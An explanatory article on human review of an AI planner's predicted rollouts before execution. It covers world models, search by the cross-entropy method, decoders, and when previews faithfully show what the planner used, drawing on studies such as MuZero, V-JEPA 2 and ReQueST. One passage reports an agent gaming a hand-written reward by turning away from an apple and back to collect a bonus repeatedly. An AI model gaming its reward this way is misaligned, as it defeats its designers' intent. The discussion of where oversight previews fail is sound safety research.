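# Human review of an AI planner's predicted rollouts before execution

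## How a planner predicts, scores and chooses, and where a human can step in

Human review of predicted rollouts is a proposed safeguard for AI agents that plan by simulation. Such an agent uses a model of its surroundings to predict the result of each of many possible courses of action, then chooses the one with the best predicted result. The agent could be a self-driving car predicting the next few seconds of traffic or a robot arm about to push a block. Under the proposal, a person looks at the prediction for the chosen course of action and approves or rejects it before the agent acts.

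The *planner* is the part of the agent that searches over candidate action sequences and picks one. The *world model* is the simulator, learned from data or built by hand, that supplies the predictions. A *rollout* is the sequence of states that the world model predicts for one candidate action sequence. The *evaluator* is the fixed function that turns a rollout into a score. The *reviewer* is the person, and the *preview* is whatever the reviewer sees of the chosen rollout, such as a line on a map, a video or a paragraph of text.

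### The planning loop

In its simplest form a world model is a function. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, write it as

$$\hat{s}_{t+1}, \hat{r}_{t+1} = f_\theta(s_t, a_t).$$

A world model takes the state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$ and predicts the next state and a reward, which is a number for how good the step was. The predicted state can be fed back in with another action to predict the state after that, and $H$ predictions in a row make a rollout $H$ steps long. Unlike a weather forecast, a world model's prediction changes with the action, so the agent can compare futures that it could itself bring about.

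Planning is then a loop in which the planner proposes action sequences, the world model rolls each one out, the evaluator scores the rollouts, and the planner keeps the best sequence. The agent executes some or all of that sequence and usually plans again from what it observes next.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a small system in which every part is easy to see. It learns from recorded camera images and actions, and it plans for simple simulated tasks such as Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The goal comes as a picture. The evaluator measures the distance between the last predicted state of the rollout, $\hat{z}_H$, and the state that corresponds to the goal picture, $z_g$:

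$$C(\hat{z}_H) = \lVert \hat{z}_H - z_g \rVert^2.$$

$C$ is a cost, so lower is better. Nothing else affects it, so the block's route and anything the agent knocks into on the way make no difference as long as the final state is the same.

*R-WoM* (2025) uses the same loop outside robotics, for agents that operate a computer. A language model proposes several candidate actions, a world model predicts the next few steps for each, and a reward function scores the predicted results.

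### Latent states and decoders

In the LeWorldModel system, the $z$ in the cost formula is a *latent state*, a vector of 192 numbers that an encoder network produces by compressing a camera frame. A frame has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers, and predicting all of them several steps ahead would be slow and error-prone. The system therefore does all its predicting and scoring with latent states.

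A person can't see a block in 192 numbers, so a reviewer needs a *decoder*, a network that turns a latent state back into an image or some other readable form. Many planners work without one. Zidan and colleagues give the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi with a world model that never reconstructs what it observes. Maes and colleagues trained a decoder, but only to inspect what the latent states contain, and their planner doesn't use it. A reviewer of their system would therefore be looking at the output of a network that had no part in the planner's choice.

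### Nine thousand rollouts behind one plan

A planner whose actions are continuous quantities, such as speeds and steering angles, cannot try every sequence. LeWorldModel and many similar systems use the cross-entropy method, a search by repeated sampling. With the settings that Maes and colleagues use for Push-T, it works like this:

1. Start with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over action sequences, with mean 0 and variance 1 for every number in the plan. Proposals at this stage are close to random.
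2. Draw 300 action sequences from the distribution.
3. Roll each one out in the world model and compute its cost.
4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, the "elites", and discard the other 270.
5. Refit the distribution: its new mean is the average of the elites, and its new variance is their variance.
6. Return to step 2, and stop after 30 rounds.

Suppose one number in the plan is a steering command. In the first round, nearly all its values fall between −2 and 2. If the steering values of the 30 elites average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3, most values in the second round fall between 0.2 and 1.4. Over successive rounds, the proposals concentrate in one region.

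Thirty rounds of 300 rollouts make 9,000, which the system computes in under a second. These settings are ordinary, and *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses the same 300 samples, 30 elites and 30 rounds. Maes and colleagues stop after ten rounds for their tasks other than Push-T, which makes 3,000 rollouts per plan.

Systems differ slightly in the final plan they output. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), the final plan is the mean of the last distribution. That mean need not match any sequence the planner sampled, so previewing it requires one more run of the world model. The version in *Bilinear World Models* (2026) executes the best-scoring sequence found during the search, which already has a rollout. Neither version guarantees the best possible plan, because the search can settle on a region that is good but not optimal.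 The chosen plan's predicted score also tends to be too favourable, because the planner selected the plan for that score.

Some planners search less widely. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, let a world model choose among only eight actions proposed by a separate robot-control network, and success over 16 tasks rose from 65% to 77%. With the cross-entropy method, however, the evaluator runs thousands of times before the reviewer's single check at the end, so the reviewer's preferences have no influence on the search. A plan the reviewer would have preferred may have dropped out in the second round.

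### A delivery robot and three routes

In an invented example, a delivery robot has a parcel for a house on the far side of a school. Its evaluator computes the cost $J = T + 3k$, where $T$ is the predicted number of minutes to the door and $k$ is the number of roads the robot crosses. The planner compares three routes.

| Route | Predicted states | $T$ | $k$ | $J$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
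| Main road | on the pavement at minute 3, crossing at minute 7, at the door at minute 11 | 11 | 1 | 14 |
| Back lane | in the lane at minute 2, crossings at minutes 4 and 6, at the door at minute 9 | 9 | 2 | 15 |
| Schoolyard | at the gate at minute 2, mid-yard at minute 4, at the door at minute 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The schoolyard plan scores well above the others. The reviewer looks at the preview, remembers that it is half past ten and the yard will be full of children on their break, and rejects the plan.

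The planner is working as designed. Its predicted times may be right to the minute, and its sums are correct, but its evaluator has no penalty for driving a heavy machine through a crowd of seven-year-olds. If the designers had added one worth more than eight minutes (the difference between 14 and 6), the planner would have chosen the main road without human intervention.

Human review is useful because the evaluator doesn't score everything the reviewer cares about. Designers can include the considerations they think of beforehand, but a person looking at a specific plan may notice one they missed. If the evaluator already scored everything the reviewer cares about, and the world model predicted well, the review would only add delay.

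In this example, rejecting the winning plan is enough because the runner-up uses a different street. After thirty rounds of the cross-entropy method, however, the surviving candidates are close together, and the second-best plan probably crosses the same schoolyard a metre to the left. The planner then has to include the reviewer's objection in its search, perhaps as a forbidden area or an extra penalty.

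An evaluator can also fail at the task it was designed for. Alrasheed and colleagues tested this on sixteen tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm. Their planner looked five steps ahead and scored each rollout by how close it came to a target. They then replaced the learned world model with the simulator, so every prediction was exact. The arm succeeded in 92% of attempts when the target was five steps away, but in 41% when it was twenty steps away. The learned model did about as well at twenty steps, succeeding in 40% of attempts.

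So at that distance the problem was the score, at least when paired with such short rollouts. Good actions do not always reduce the distance to the target. For example, a gripper may have to move around an object before grasping it. And when the target lies far beyond the end of the rollout, good and bad candidates can finish about equally far from it. A reviewer of one of these plans might have seen an accurate prediction of an arm making no progress.

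### Where the person stands

With an *approval gate*, the agent doesn't act until the reviewer approves. Under monitoring with override, the agent acts while a person watches and can interrupt. The difference is clearest when the person is distracted or unsure and does nothing. The delivery robot then stays where it is if there is an approval gate, but drives into the schoolyard if there is only monitoring.

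*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by the user's role. The agents it describes write plans in words, for jobs such as researching the economic impact of generative AI, but the levels also apply to planners that predict rollouts. At level 3, the agent submits a plan for review and revises it in response to the user's comments. At level 4, the agent displays its plan only "for transparency" and proceeds, returning to the user when it gets stuck or when an action is consequential enough to need approval. At level 5, the user has activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

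The labels are slightly misleading. Feng and colleagues call the level 4 user an "approver", but this user approves individual actions, never the plan. The closest thing to an approval gate for plans is at level 3, where the user is called a "consultant". Level 4 also depends on the agent recognising which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge may be hard to do reliably. Requiring approval for every plan avoids that difficulty but slows the process, because a planner that finds a plan in less than a second will spend most of its time waiting for a person to read it.

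People can also inspect rollouts while the agent is still in training. Some agents do not search at run time. Zidan and colleagues describe one such family, Dreamer, which uses rollouts imagined in the world model to train a *policy*, a network that maps the current state directly to an action. Once training ends, the agent can run the policy without the world model. Someone could review a sample of the imagined rollouts during training and intervene if the policy were learning to choose bad actions.

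That would be a judgement about the policy's general tendencies. The deployed agent will meet situations that the sample did not cover, and nobody will see a particular action before it happens. The proposal to review plans before execution concerns run-time review, which examines one plan from the agent's current state. This is how the reviewer of the delivery robot could take the time of day into account.

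### Faithful previews and accurate rollouts

A reviewer who approves a plan relies on the preview to show what the planner predicted and on that prediction to come true. A *faithful preview* shows the prediction that the planner's choice depends on, and an *accurate rollout* matches what happens when the agent executes the plan. A preview can be faithful even if the rollout is inaccurate, and vice versa.

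Suppose the preview shows the schoolyard route as the world model predicted it, but the far gate is locked. The preview is faithful to the rollout, but the rollout is inaccurate. Now suppose the world model correctly predicts, in latent states, that the yard will be crowded and that the robot will lose time weaving through it. The decoder was trained on footage from the summer holidays and shows the yard empty, so the reviewer approves the route from an unfaithful preview of an accurate rollout.

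Maes and colleagues decoded rollouts from a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, and compared them with real footage. The decoded images kept the layout of the scene and the movement of the cube, but lost the orientation of the gripper as the rollout went on. They also trained small networks to read physical quantities from the latent states. The readings correlated with the true values at 0.998 for the gripper's position, but at only 0.213 for its angle of rotation, so most of the information about the angle was apparently missing before decoding. The decoder still has to draw the gripper at some angle, so a reviewer who rejected a plan because the gripper looked askew would probably be objecting to a detail that the decoder had filled in.

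## The proposal to review plans before execution, and what it assumes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a check of this kind in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about AI systems far more capable than people. Katja Grace summarises the passage in a reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 15* (2014). Bostrom calls a system a *genie* if it carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next, and a *sovereign* if it acts on its own to pursue goals that may be long-range. Either could have a preview function that describes what the system will do before it does it.

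Grace doubts that previewing plans would help in the worst cases. A genie might try to do what you want but slightly misunderstand your values, so that its plan would end in catastrophe. The future is too big to describe in full, so the genie has to summarise it. The fatal detail is probably subtle, because the genie gets most of your values right. The genie will mention that detail only if it has some reason to, and it probably won't have one if it doesn't know how it is wrong about your values. Grace thinks a preview could help in a middle ground, where the system is unsure whether a feature of the outcome would bother you.

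Her argument is strongest when the system writes the summary itself. A planner that draws its whole route on a map does not choose what to mention, but its designers made that choice in advance by using a map. A map of the delivery robot's route would show the schoolyard but not the children.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an article from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, makes a related proposal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like competence. It covers systems that follow a series of human orders, each limited in scope. According to the article, such a system can query its user before and during a task, but it has to recognise when a situation is ambiguous. Feng and colleagues' level 4 agents face the same difficulty. Requiring approval for every plan avoids it.

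In the discussion under the article, one contributor outlines a fuller version of the proposal, an "online genie". The genie describes its plans and their probable consequences, people check them, the genie acts, and people look at the results and make further requests. To keep the checking manageable, the genie would try to avoid unnecessary side effects and report the large effects it still expects.

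Another contributor objects to the amount of human effort required. Every medium-term or long-term decision would need a person, and if that person relied on other AI systems to decide, those systems would need human decisions too, so the effort could multiply very quickly. The suggested alternative is a system that predicts what the person would say and asks the real person only occasionally. Its defender argues that it would fail catastrophically only if it predicted wrongly or if the original arrangement would have failed too. That seems right, but wrong predictions are most likely in unusual situations, where a reviewer is also most likely to notice something the designers missed.

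### From an idea to a display

*Prospection* (Paxton, Bisk and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that could produce such a preview. A simulated robot arm faces four coloured cubes and receives a written command to stack one on another. A neural network uses the command and the camera images to predict a sequence of subgoals, such as grasping the yellow cube and moving it to the red one. It also predicts an image of the scene for each subgoal and a target position for the gripper.

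Paxton and colleagues suggest that a future user could look at the predicted subgoals and give final confirmation. A dissatisfied user could type a new command, or the system could generate another sequence. The researchers did not test this proposal. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, wrote the commands, but nobody reviewed a plan.

The results still give a rough idea of how much confirmation could raise the success rate. The arm succeeded in 77.1% of trials with the workers' commands, and in 90.4% when the researchers supplied the correct subgoals. So if a user rejected every wrong sequence and eventually got a correct one, the success rate might rise by about 13 percentage points. Nearly one attempt in ten would still fail after the user approved the correct subgoals, for example because of small errors in positioning the gripper.

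Some of the mistakes would be easy to catch. When a command said to put the blue block on the "other" one without naming a colour, the system always chose the red block. A user who meant the green one would see the mistake immediately in a picture of the blue block on the red one.

This system predicts one sequence from the command rather than searching thousands of candidates for the best score, so it avoids the problem of a plan that looks good because the planner selected it for looking good.

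### Correcting the world model in words

*Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that presents an imagined trajectory as its plan. The reviewer can correct the agent's actions and can also correct its world model in ordinary language. If someone tells a robot that the floor is slippery, its predictions change for every task that involves the floor, whereas correcting an action may improve only one task.

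They tested the idea in a simple game on a 10 by 10 grid. The player must fetch a message and deliver it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. Fetching the message earns 0.5 points and delivering it earns 1 more, so a perfect game scores 1.5. Touching the enemy, or reaching the goal without the message, loses 1 point and ends the game. Each game has a three-sentence manual that describes each character's role and how it moves, for example that the plane is fleeing and has the message.

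The experiment simulated a plan review as follows:

1. An agent with an untrained policy faces an unfamiliar game, which it may not play during training.
2. The world model receives the manual, which stands in for a person's spoken corrections.
3. The world model generates an imagined game using the agent's policy, and this is the plan.
4. An expert names the best action for each state in the plan, and the agent's policy learns from these corrections.
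5. After training, the agent plays the real game.

The baseline was a world model that ignored the manual. A third world model received the manual's content already sorted into roles and movements, to show how much reading the manual better could help. The table gives average scores in the real games, with 95% confidence intervals. The easy games have new combinations of characters, the medium games have familiar combinations with new roles or movements, and the hard games have both new combinations and new roles or movements.

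| World model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the manual | 0.75 ± 0.16 | −0.41 ± 0.21 | −0.21 ± 0.21 |
| Reads the manual | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 0.96 ± 0.17 | 0.62 ± 0.21 |
| Receives the manual's content already sorted | 1.04 ± 0.13 | 0.85 ± 0.20 | 0.91 ± 0.18 |

The improvement is large in the medium and hard games. Zhang and colleagues' introduction describes the gain in the hardest setting as three to four times the reward, but the ratio means little because the starting score is negative. In another version, the expert replaced the agent's plan with its own. The manual helped there too, even with a deliberately weaker expert, although the score in the hard games with that expert was only 0.13.

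No people took part in the simulated reviews. The expert in the table was a hand-written program, and trained policies played that role in the other version. The expert corrected plans in every condition, so the difference between the first two rows measures the value of the manual, not of review. The simulation also included no decision to approve or reject a plan.

The experiment shows that true statements about the world can improve plans that an agent learns in imagination. It does not show whether a person watching an imagined game would spot the error and supply the right statement. In one example, the world model without the manual treated a whale as the enemy, although the whale was carrying the message. The imagined game looks coherent, so a reviewer would have to know the whale's role already to notice the mistake.

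### Judging imagined behaviour before deployment

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes an older method, ReQueST, in which people judge imagined behaviour while the agent is still in training. A world model generates hypothetical behaviour, a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and a neural network called the *reward model* learns to predict the labels. The planner then uses the reward model as its evaluator.

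ReQueST searches for behaviour that is worth asking about. It chooses the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_\phi(\tau).$$

Here $J$ measures how informative the user's labels would be, $p_\phi$ is the probability that a learned model assigns to the trajectory, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to realism. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of $J$, which respectively favour trajectories on which the reward model is uncertain, those with a high predicted reward, those with a low predicted reward, and those unlike the ones the user has already labelled.

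The trajectories with a high predicted reward are close to what a reviewer of plans would see, since they show what an agent would do if it maximised the current reward model. In a simple navigation task, the reward model had learned that moving up and to the right was good, so it wrongly gave high scores to positions far beyond the goal. ReQueST produced examples in the top right corner and the user labelled them neutral, which corrected the reward model before any agent could exploit the error. Later high-scoring examples were in the goal area.

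In the same task, the reward model learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and the deployed agent never entered one. Agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time. The test favoured the new method, though. Reddy and colleagues deliberately started the training runs far from the trap and the test runs close to it, so methods that learned only from visited states rarely encountered the trap during training. They also wrote the rules of motion by hand, and the "user" was a program that had access to the true rewards.

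*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used feedback from real people. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena, and a world model was trained on the recordings. Contractors then watched short clips generated by the model and drew a curve with the mouse to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. This took 8 hours for the first 500 clips and 2 hours for another 200.

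The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards by trial and error, ate all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Across different arena sizes, ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, all caused by contractors' mistakes while exploring.

Rahtz and colleagues also considered something closer to plan review: running the finished agent inside the learned world model to see whether it behaves safely before deploying it. They concluded that their world models were not good enough for this, because the predictions did not reliably stay coherent for a whole episode or match the real arena closely. Apples appeared and disappeared, and long predictions sometimes turned into a jumble of colours.

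ReQueST addresses a weakness of late review because its planner uses the learned reward model to score every candidate in its search, but nobody can veto a particular plan. Rahtz and colleagues' deployed agent compared 128 rollouts of 100 steps, executed the first 50 steps of the best one and then planned again. Requiring human approval of each plan would have stopped it up to 18 times in an episode that lasts about 15 seconds. Waiting for approval is practical when engineers check a Mars rover's drive before sending it, but probably not for a robot in a busy kitchen.

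### Why people want to see the plan first

Most obviously, a reviewer can stop harm before it happens. The standard agent in the apple task had to fall off the edge to learn about it, which would be unacceptable if the agent were a car. Monitoring doesn't always solve this, because some accidents happen too quickly to interrupt. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the gripper opens, and by then it is too late to intervene. A reviewer who sees the gripper open in the preview can still reject the plan.

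People may also be able to judge outcomes that they could not specify in advance. The contractors could see how close an apple was, but writing a program to compute this from the pixels would have been hard. Rahtz and colleagues did write one part of the reward by hand, a bonus of 100 points for eating an apple. Because an apple disappears when the agent eats it, the agent got the bonus whenever the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. The agent sometimes walked up to an apple, turned sharply until the apple was out of view, and turned back to collect the bonus again. Someone watching the agent turn back and forth would soon see that something was wrong, even though the loophole is easy to miss in the formula.

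Finally, a plan is easier to discuss than the weights of a neural network. A reviewer can raise a specific objection to a plan, such as "don't go through the yard" or "that floor is wet". Rahtz and colleagues' world model had 50 million parameters, and a reviewer could not object to any of them individually.

Rollouts can also help locate a fault. When one of their agents turned away from a visible apple, Rahtz and colleagues inspected the rollouts it had not chosen. Some of these led to the apple, so the search had included the right plan, but the reward model had assigned it no reward. This is a good reason to show reviewers some of the rejected plans as well as the chosen one.

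I think these are substantial advantages, and they

 hold even if a reviewer catches only some of the bad plans. Relying on an approval asks for more.

### Five conditions

Suppose the delivery robot's reviewer has rejected the schoolyard route, and the planner now proposes the main road. The preview map shows the robot crossing at the traffic lights, and the reviewer approves the plan. The reviewer can conclude that the robot will behave acceptably only if five conditions hold, each listed below with an example of what could happen if it alone failed.

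1. **The preview is faithful.** *Failure:* the planner's prediction has the robot crossing between parked cars, but the drawing software moves the line to the nearest marked crossing.
2. **The agent carries out the approved plan.** *Failure:* the robot plans again after a minute. The reviewer's rejection applied only to the earlier search, so the planner picks the schoolyard, and nobody reviews the new plan.
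3. **The prediction comes true, although the planner selected the plan for its good prediction.** *Failure:* the world model predicts that the lights will give the robot thirty seconds to cross. They give it ten, and the robot is still in the road when the traffic starts. The route won partly because of this error.
4. **The preview shows what matters.** *Failure:* the world model correctly predicts that the robot will push through a queue at a bus stop, but the map doesn't show people.
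5. **The reviewer judges the preview correctly.** *Failure:* the preview does show the queue, but this is the reviewer's fortieth plan of the morning, and the reviewer doesn't notice.

If all five assumptions hold, approval guarantees an acceptable outcome. The reviewer correctly judges the displayed future acceptable, the display omits nothing important and matches the planner's prediction, and the agent carries out the plan with the predicted result. If any assumption fails, an approved plan can still turn out well, but approval no longer guarantees it.

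A faithful preview may not be enough. In the bus-stop example, a map marked with times can show everything the robot's evaluator counts but leave out the queue.

Rejecting a plan requires less than approving one. A reviewer who sees the robot heading for a crowded schoolyard in the preview doesn't need to know whether the predicted arrival time is accurate. The preview only needs to reveal one serious fault, and the agent needs to obey the rejection.

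The conditions will not hold every time, so it helps to know how their failures add up. Let $f_i$ be the fraction of approved plans for which condition $i$ fails. An approved plan can be unacceptable only if at least one condition has failed, so

$$P(\text{unacceptable} \mid \text{approved}) \le f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + f_4 + f_5.$$

If each of the five conditions fails for 2% of approved plans, at most 10% of approved plans are unacceptable. This bound holds even if the failures tend to occur together. The highest failure rate can dominate the bound. If a reviewer misjudges 30% of the approved plans, for example, the other four rates matter little. The objection that people cannot check a superhuman system's plans is equivalent to the claim that $f_5$ would be very large.

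None of these experiments measured the five rates with real people approving plans. Measuring them on typical plans would not be enough, because approved plans have been selected twice, first by the planner and then by the reviewer. A world model that is wrong about 2% of randomly chosen plans could be wrong about a much larger share of the plans that score best.

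## Whether the preview shows the prediction the planner used

Whether a preview is faithful depends mostly on the system's design, and an engineer can often check by tracing what goes into the evaluator. Three arrangements are common, and all can look equally convincing on a screen. In some systems, the preview is what the evaluator scored, such as a route in map coordinates. In others, the evaluator scored latent states, and the preview is an image decoded from them. The preview can also be a separate account, such as a sentence of explanation, that the system produces alongside the action.

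### Previews that the evaluator scores

A map of the delivery robot's route is the simplest case. The evaluator scores the route from its positions and times, and the map plots the same positions. The drawing software could still distort the positions or omit the times. Without the times, the reviewer would not see that the planner chose the schoolyard route because it takes six minutes. An engineer can find either fault by comparing the drawing with the planner's numbers.

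Some robots plan with generated video instead. One network generates a video of the robot doing the task, and another, called an *inverse model*, infers which action would produce the change from each frame to the next. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) lists the need for an inverse model as a drawback of such methods, but the arrangement is attractive to a reviewer because the robot's actions are computed from the same video the reviewer watches.

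But the video doesn't specify every detail of an action. A gripper holding an egg looks much the same whether it squeezes gently or slightly too hard, so the inverse model has to supply the force, and the reviewer can't check it. The video may also show something impossible, such as a cup sliding towards the hand by itself. The preview would still be faithful, because the robot would act on it, but the rollout would be inaccurate.

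Cui, Arnaud and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMSTEER*, describe a robot arm whose world model predicts latent states but whose evaluator scores pictures. A pretrained policy proposes five short action sequences, and the system adds eight simple ones, such as moving left or closing the gripper. It handles each of the 13 candidates as follows:

1. The world model predicts ten steps of latent states.
2. A decoder turns each latent state into an image.
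3. A separate network, the value model $V$, compares each image $\hat{o}_j$ with the one before it and estimates how much progress the robot has made on the written instruction $\ell$.
4. The system adds up the ten estimates.

$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{10} V(\hat{o}_{j-1}, \hat{o}_j, \ell)$$

The robot executes the candidate with the highest $S$. Two rollouts with identical images get identical scores, even if their latent states differ, so a reviewer who watches the images sees everything that can affect the score. If the decoder invents an object, that object also affects the score. The preview is still faithful to the prediction the planner used, so the mistake counts as an inaccurate rollout.

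The scores affect what the robot does. With unfamiliar objects, it succeeded in 53 of 80 trials when it chose candidates by score, and in none when it chose them at random from the same kind of set.

To understand the planner's choice, the reviewer has to see the camera view that the value model used. The world model can handle up to four views, but the value model uses only one. Cui and colleagues saw the value model rank candidates wrongly when different outcomes looked alike from that camera. A reviewer with a better view might see the gripper miss the object, which would be a good reason to reject the plan but would not explain why the planner chose it.

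### Pictures that the evaluator never uses

Most planners with latent states never look at a picture of the future. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a world model on about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. Its encoder turns each camera frame into a 16 by 16 grid of vectors, with 1,408 numbers in each vector. The planner compares the predicted grid $\hat{z}$ with the grid $z_g$ for a picture of the goal, and adds up the absolute differences:

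$$\mathcal{E} = \lVert \hat{z} - z_g \rVert_1.$$

That sum covers 360,448 numbers, while the frame has only 196,608 (256 by 256 pixels with three colour values each). A predicted grid need not be the encoding of any possible picture, so many different grids must decode to the same image. The reviewer can't see differences between these grids that the planner can detect.

Assran and colleagues trained their decoder separately, after the encoder was finished. They ran the encoder on robot footage and trained the decoder to turn each grid back into its frame, minimizing squared error. They then applied the decoder, unchanged, to the predicted grids to help interpret the rollouts. Zhou and colleagues did much the same for DINO-WM, which plans in mazes, pushes blocks and handles rope in simulation. They call their decoder "entirely optional". Performance got worse when they let the decoder's errors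 influence the world model's training, so predictions that are easier to turn into images are not necessarily better for planning.

A planner built on a video generator can choose actions without using the generated video. Assran and colleagues built a planner on Cosmos, a world model that generates video, and scored its candidates by comparing latent states with the encoded goal. A reviewer might reasonably assume that the planner had scored the video instead.

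A preview could leave out information the planner used to choose a plan. Suppose a latent state consists of two numbers, the robot's position and how crowded its surroundings are. The goal is $(10, 0)$, at the door with nobody around, and the cost is the squared distance from the goal. One plan ends at the door in a crowd, at $(10, 3)$, and has a cost of 9. Another stops two metres short on an empty pavement, at $(8, 0)$, and has a cost of 4, so the planner chooses it. If the decoder draws only the position, the reviewer sees the robot stop short of the door for no apparent reason.

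Decoders can also add things. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to draw, for each latent state $z$, the average of the training frames $o$ that go with it:

$$q^*(z) = \mathbb{E}[\,o \mid z\,].$$

Suppose the latent state contains no information about whether the schoolyard is crowded, and 30% of the matching training frames show children in the same places. The ideal output is a yard with faint children at 30% strength. This blur is useful because the reviewer can see that something is undetermined. But if all the footage comes from the summer holidays, the average is a sharp picture of an empty yard, with no sign of the uncertainty. A decoder that generates one sharp possibility at random would be worse still, because the empty yard or the crowd would look equally certain.

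Assran and colleagues chose a decoder without random sampling, partly to make it a better tool for interpretation. But some of the blur in their images probably comes from the decoder's limited capacity, so a blurry patch doesn't always mean the prediction is vague.

### MuZero and value equivalence

Even a perfect decoder can only show what the latent states contain. Zidan and colleagues describe the V-JEPA models as learning the predictable and relevant aspects of the future rather than reconstructing every detail. MuZero's training does not require the latent states to describe the scene at all.

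The theory behind this uses the *value* of a state, meaning the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards. A *Bellman update* computes it by looking one step ahead:

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\big].$$

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same updates. When the agent follows policy $\pi$, the update is the expected value of $r + \gamma v(s')$, where $r$ is the reward for its next action, $s'$ is the state it arrives in, $v$ gives the estimated value of that state, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), points out that a model learned on this principle can ignore aspects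 of the environment unrelated to the task.

The delivery robot's task is to keep travel time and road crossings low. If a crowd would not slow the robot down, a crowded schoolyard and an empty one have the same value, and a value-equivalent model can represent both with the same latent state. No decoder could then show the reviewer whether children are present. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because the model can omit what the reviewer is there to notice.

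MuZero has three networks, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, write as

$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k).$$

The planner's model has three parts. The first encodes what the agent has observed as a latent state $s^0$. The second predicts the next latent state and the reward, and the third predicts a policy and a value. Training compares the predicted rewards, values and policies with targets from actual play and from the agent's own searches, but it doesn't compare the latent states with what the agent later observes.

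de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, looked at the consequences in MountainCar, a simple task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They followed one sequence of actions in two ways. In one, they encoded each real state as the car reached it. In the other, they encoded only the starting state and let the model predict the rest. Ideally the two paths through the latent space would coincide, but the predicted states occupied a completely different region. The same thing happened in repeated experiments.

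A decoder trained on encoded real frames would therefore receive unfamiliar inputs whenever it drew one of these rollouts. V-JEPA 2 and DINO-WM are less prone to this problem because their training penalises the difference between each predicted latent state and the encoding of the real next frame. De Vries and colleagues added a similar penalty to MuZero, which brought the paths closer together. The agent then learned MountainCar faster, but the penalty gave no clear benefit in CartPole, a pole-balancing task. Their results are also somewhat encouraging for decoders, since MuZero's encoder had recovered much of the layout of the true states without being trained to.

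A reviewer could look at the numbers MuZero predicts instead of a picture. These would be faithful, since the search uses them, but a value of 0.8 doesn't give the reviewer anything specific to object to. The numbers are also less reliable for unusual plans. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared predicted and actual rewards in CartPole, a lunar-landing task and the Atari game Breakout. The predictions were close to perfect over very short horizons, but the models were not fully value equivalent, because the errors grew with longer action sequences and were larger for sequences the agent would rarely choose.

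In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder, which should give the decoder's pictures the best chance of being accurate. In Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the decoder drew familiar positions well. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, it left out the ball. The agent still averaged about 359 points, against 383 for a version without a decoder.

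The agent very likely used some information about the ball to score that well. The latent state may contain the ball's position in a form the decoder did not learn to decode, or it may contain only the right direction to move the paddle. The ball is the most important object in the game, but it covers so few of the image's 9,216 pixels that omitting it adds almost nothing to the decoder's average error.

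Guei and colleagues also varied how much weight the training gave to the pictures. The Breakout pictures were mostly wrong at the two lower weights and much better at the two higher ones. With an added term to keep the latent states consistent, the agents averaged 384 and 382 points at the lower weights and 359 at both higher ones. The differences show no clear trend and don't suggest that an agent with clearer pictures chooses better actions. Someone inspecting the previews would have ranked these agents quite differently from their scores.

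### When there is no single rollout behind the action

A system that explains itself in words can leave out whatever decided the action, or give a reason that had no effect on it. If the system writes the explanation first and then uses it to choose, the explanation can affect the action. If one network produces the explanation and the action side by side, the two may agree only because they come from the same inputs. Researchers have tested such explanations in settings such as self-driving cars.

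A preview for an agent of the Dreamer family is also a separate account, even if it is a video. Such an agent learns its policy from imagined rollouts but runs none when it acts. An engineer could still run the world model on the actions the policy would take and show the result to a reviewer. That forecast might be accurate, and a predicted collision is a good reason to stop the agent. But the agent would have chosen the same action without the forecast, and it made no prediction of its own at run time that the preview could show. The predictions that shaped the choice, perhaps millions of them, were made during training, and their influence is now spread over the policy's weights.

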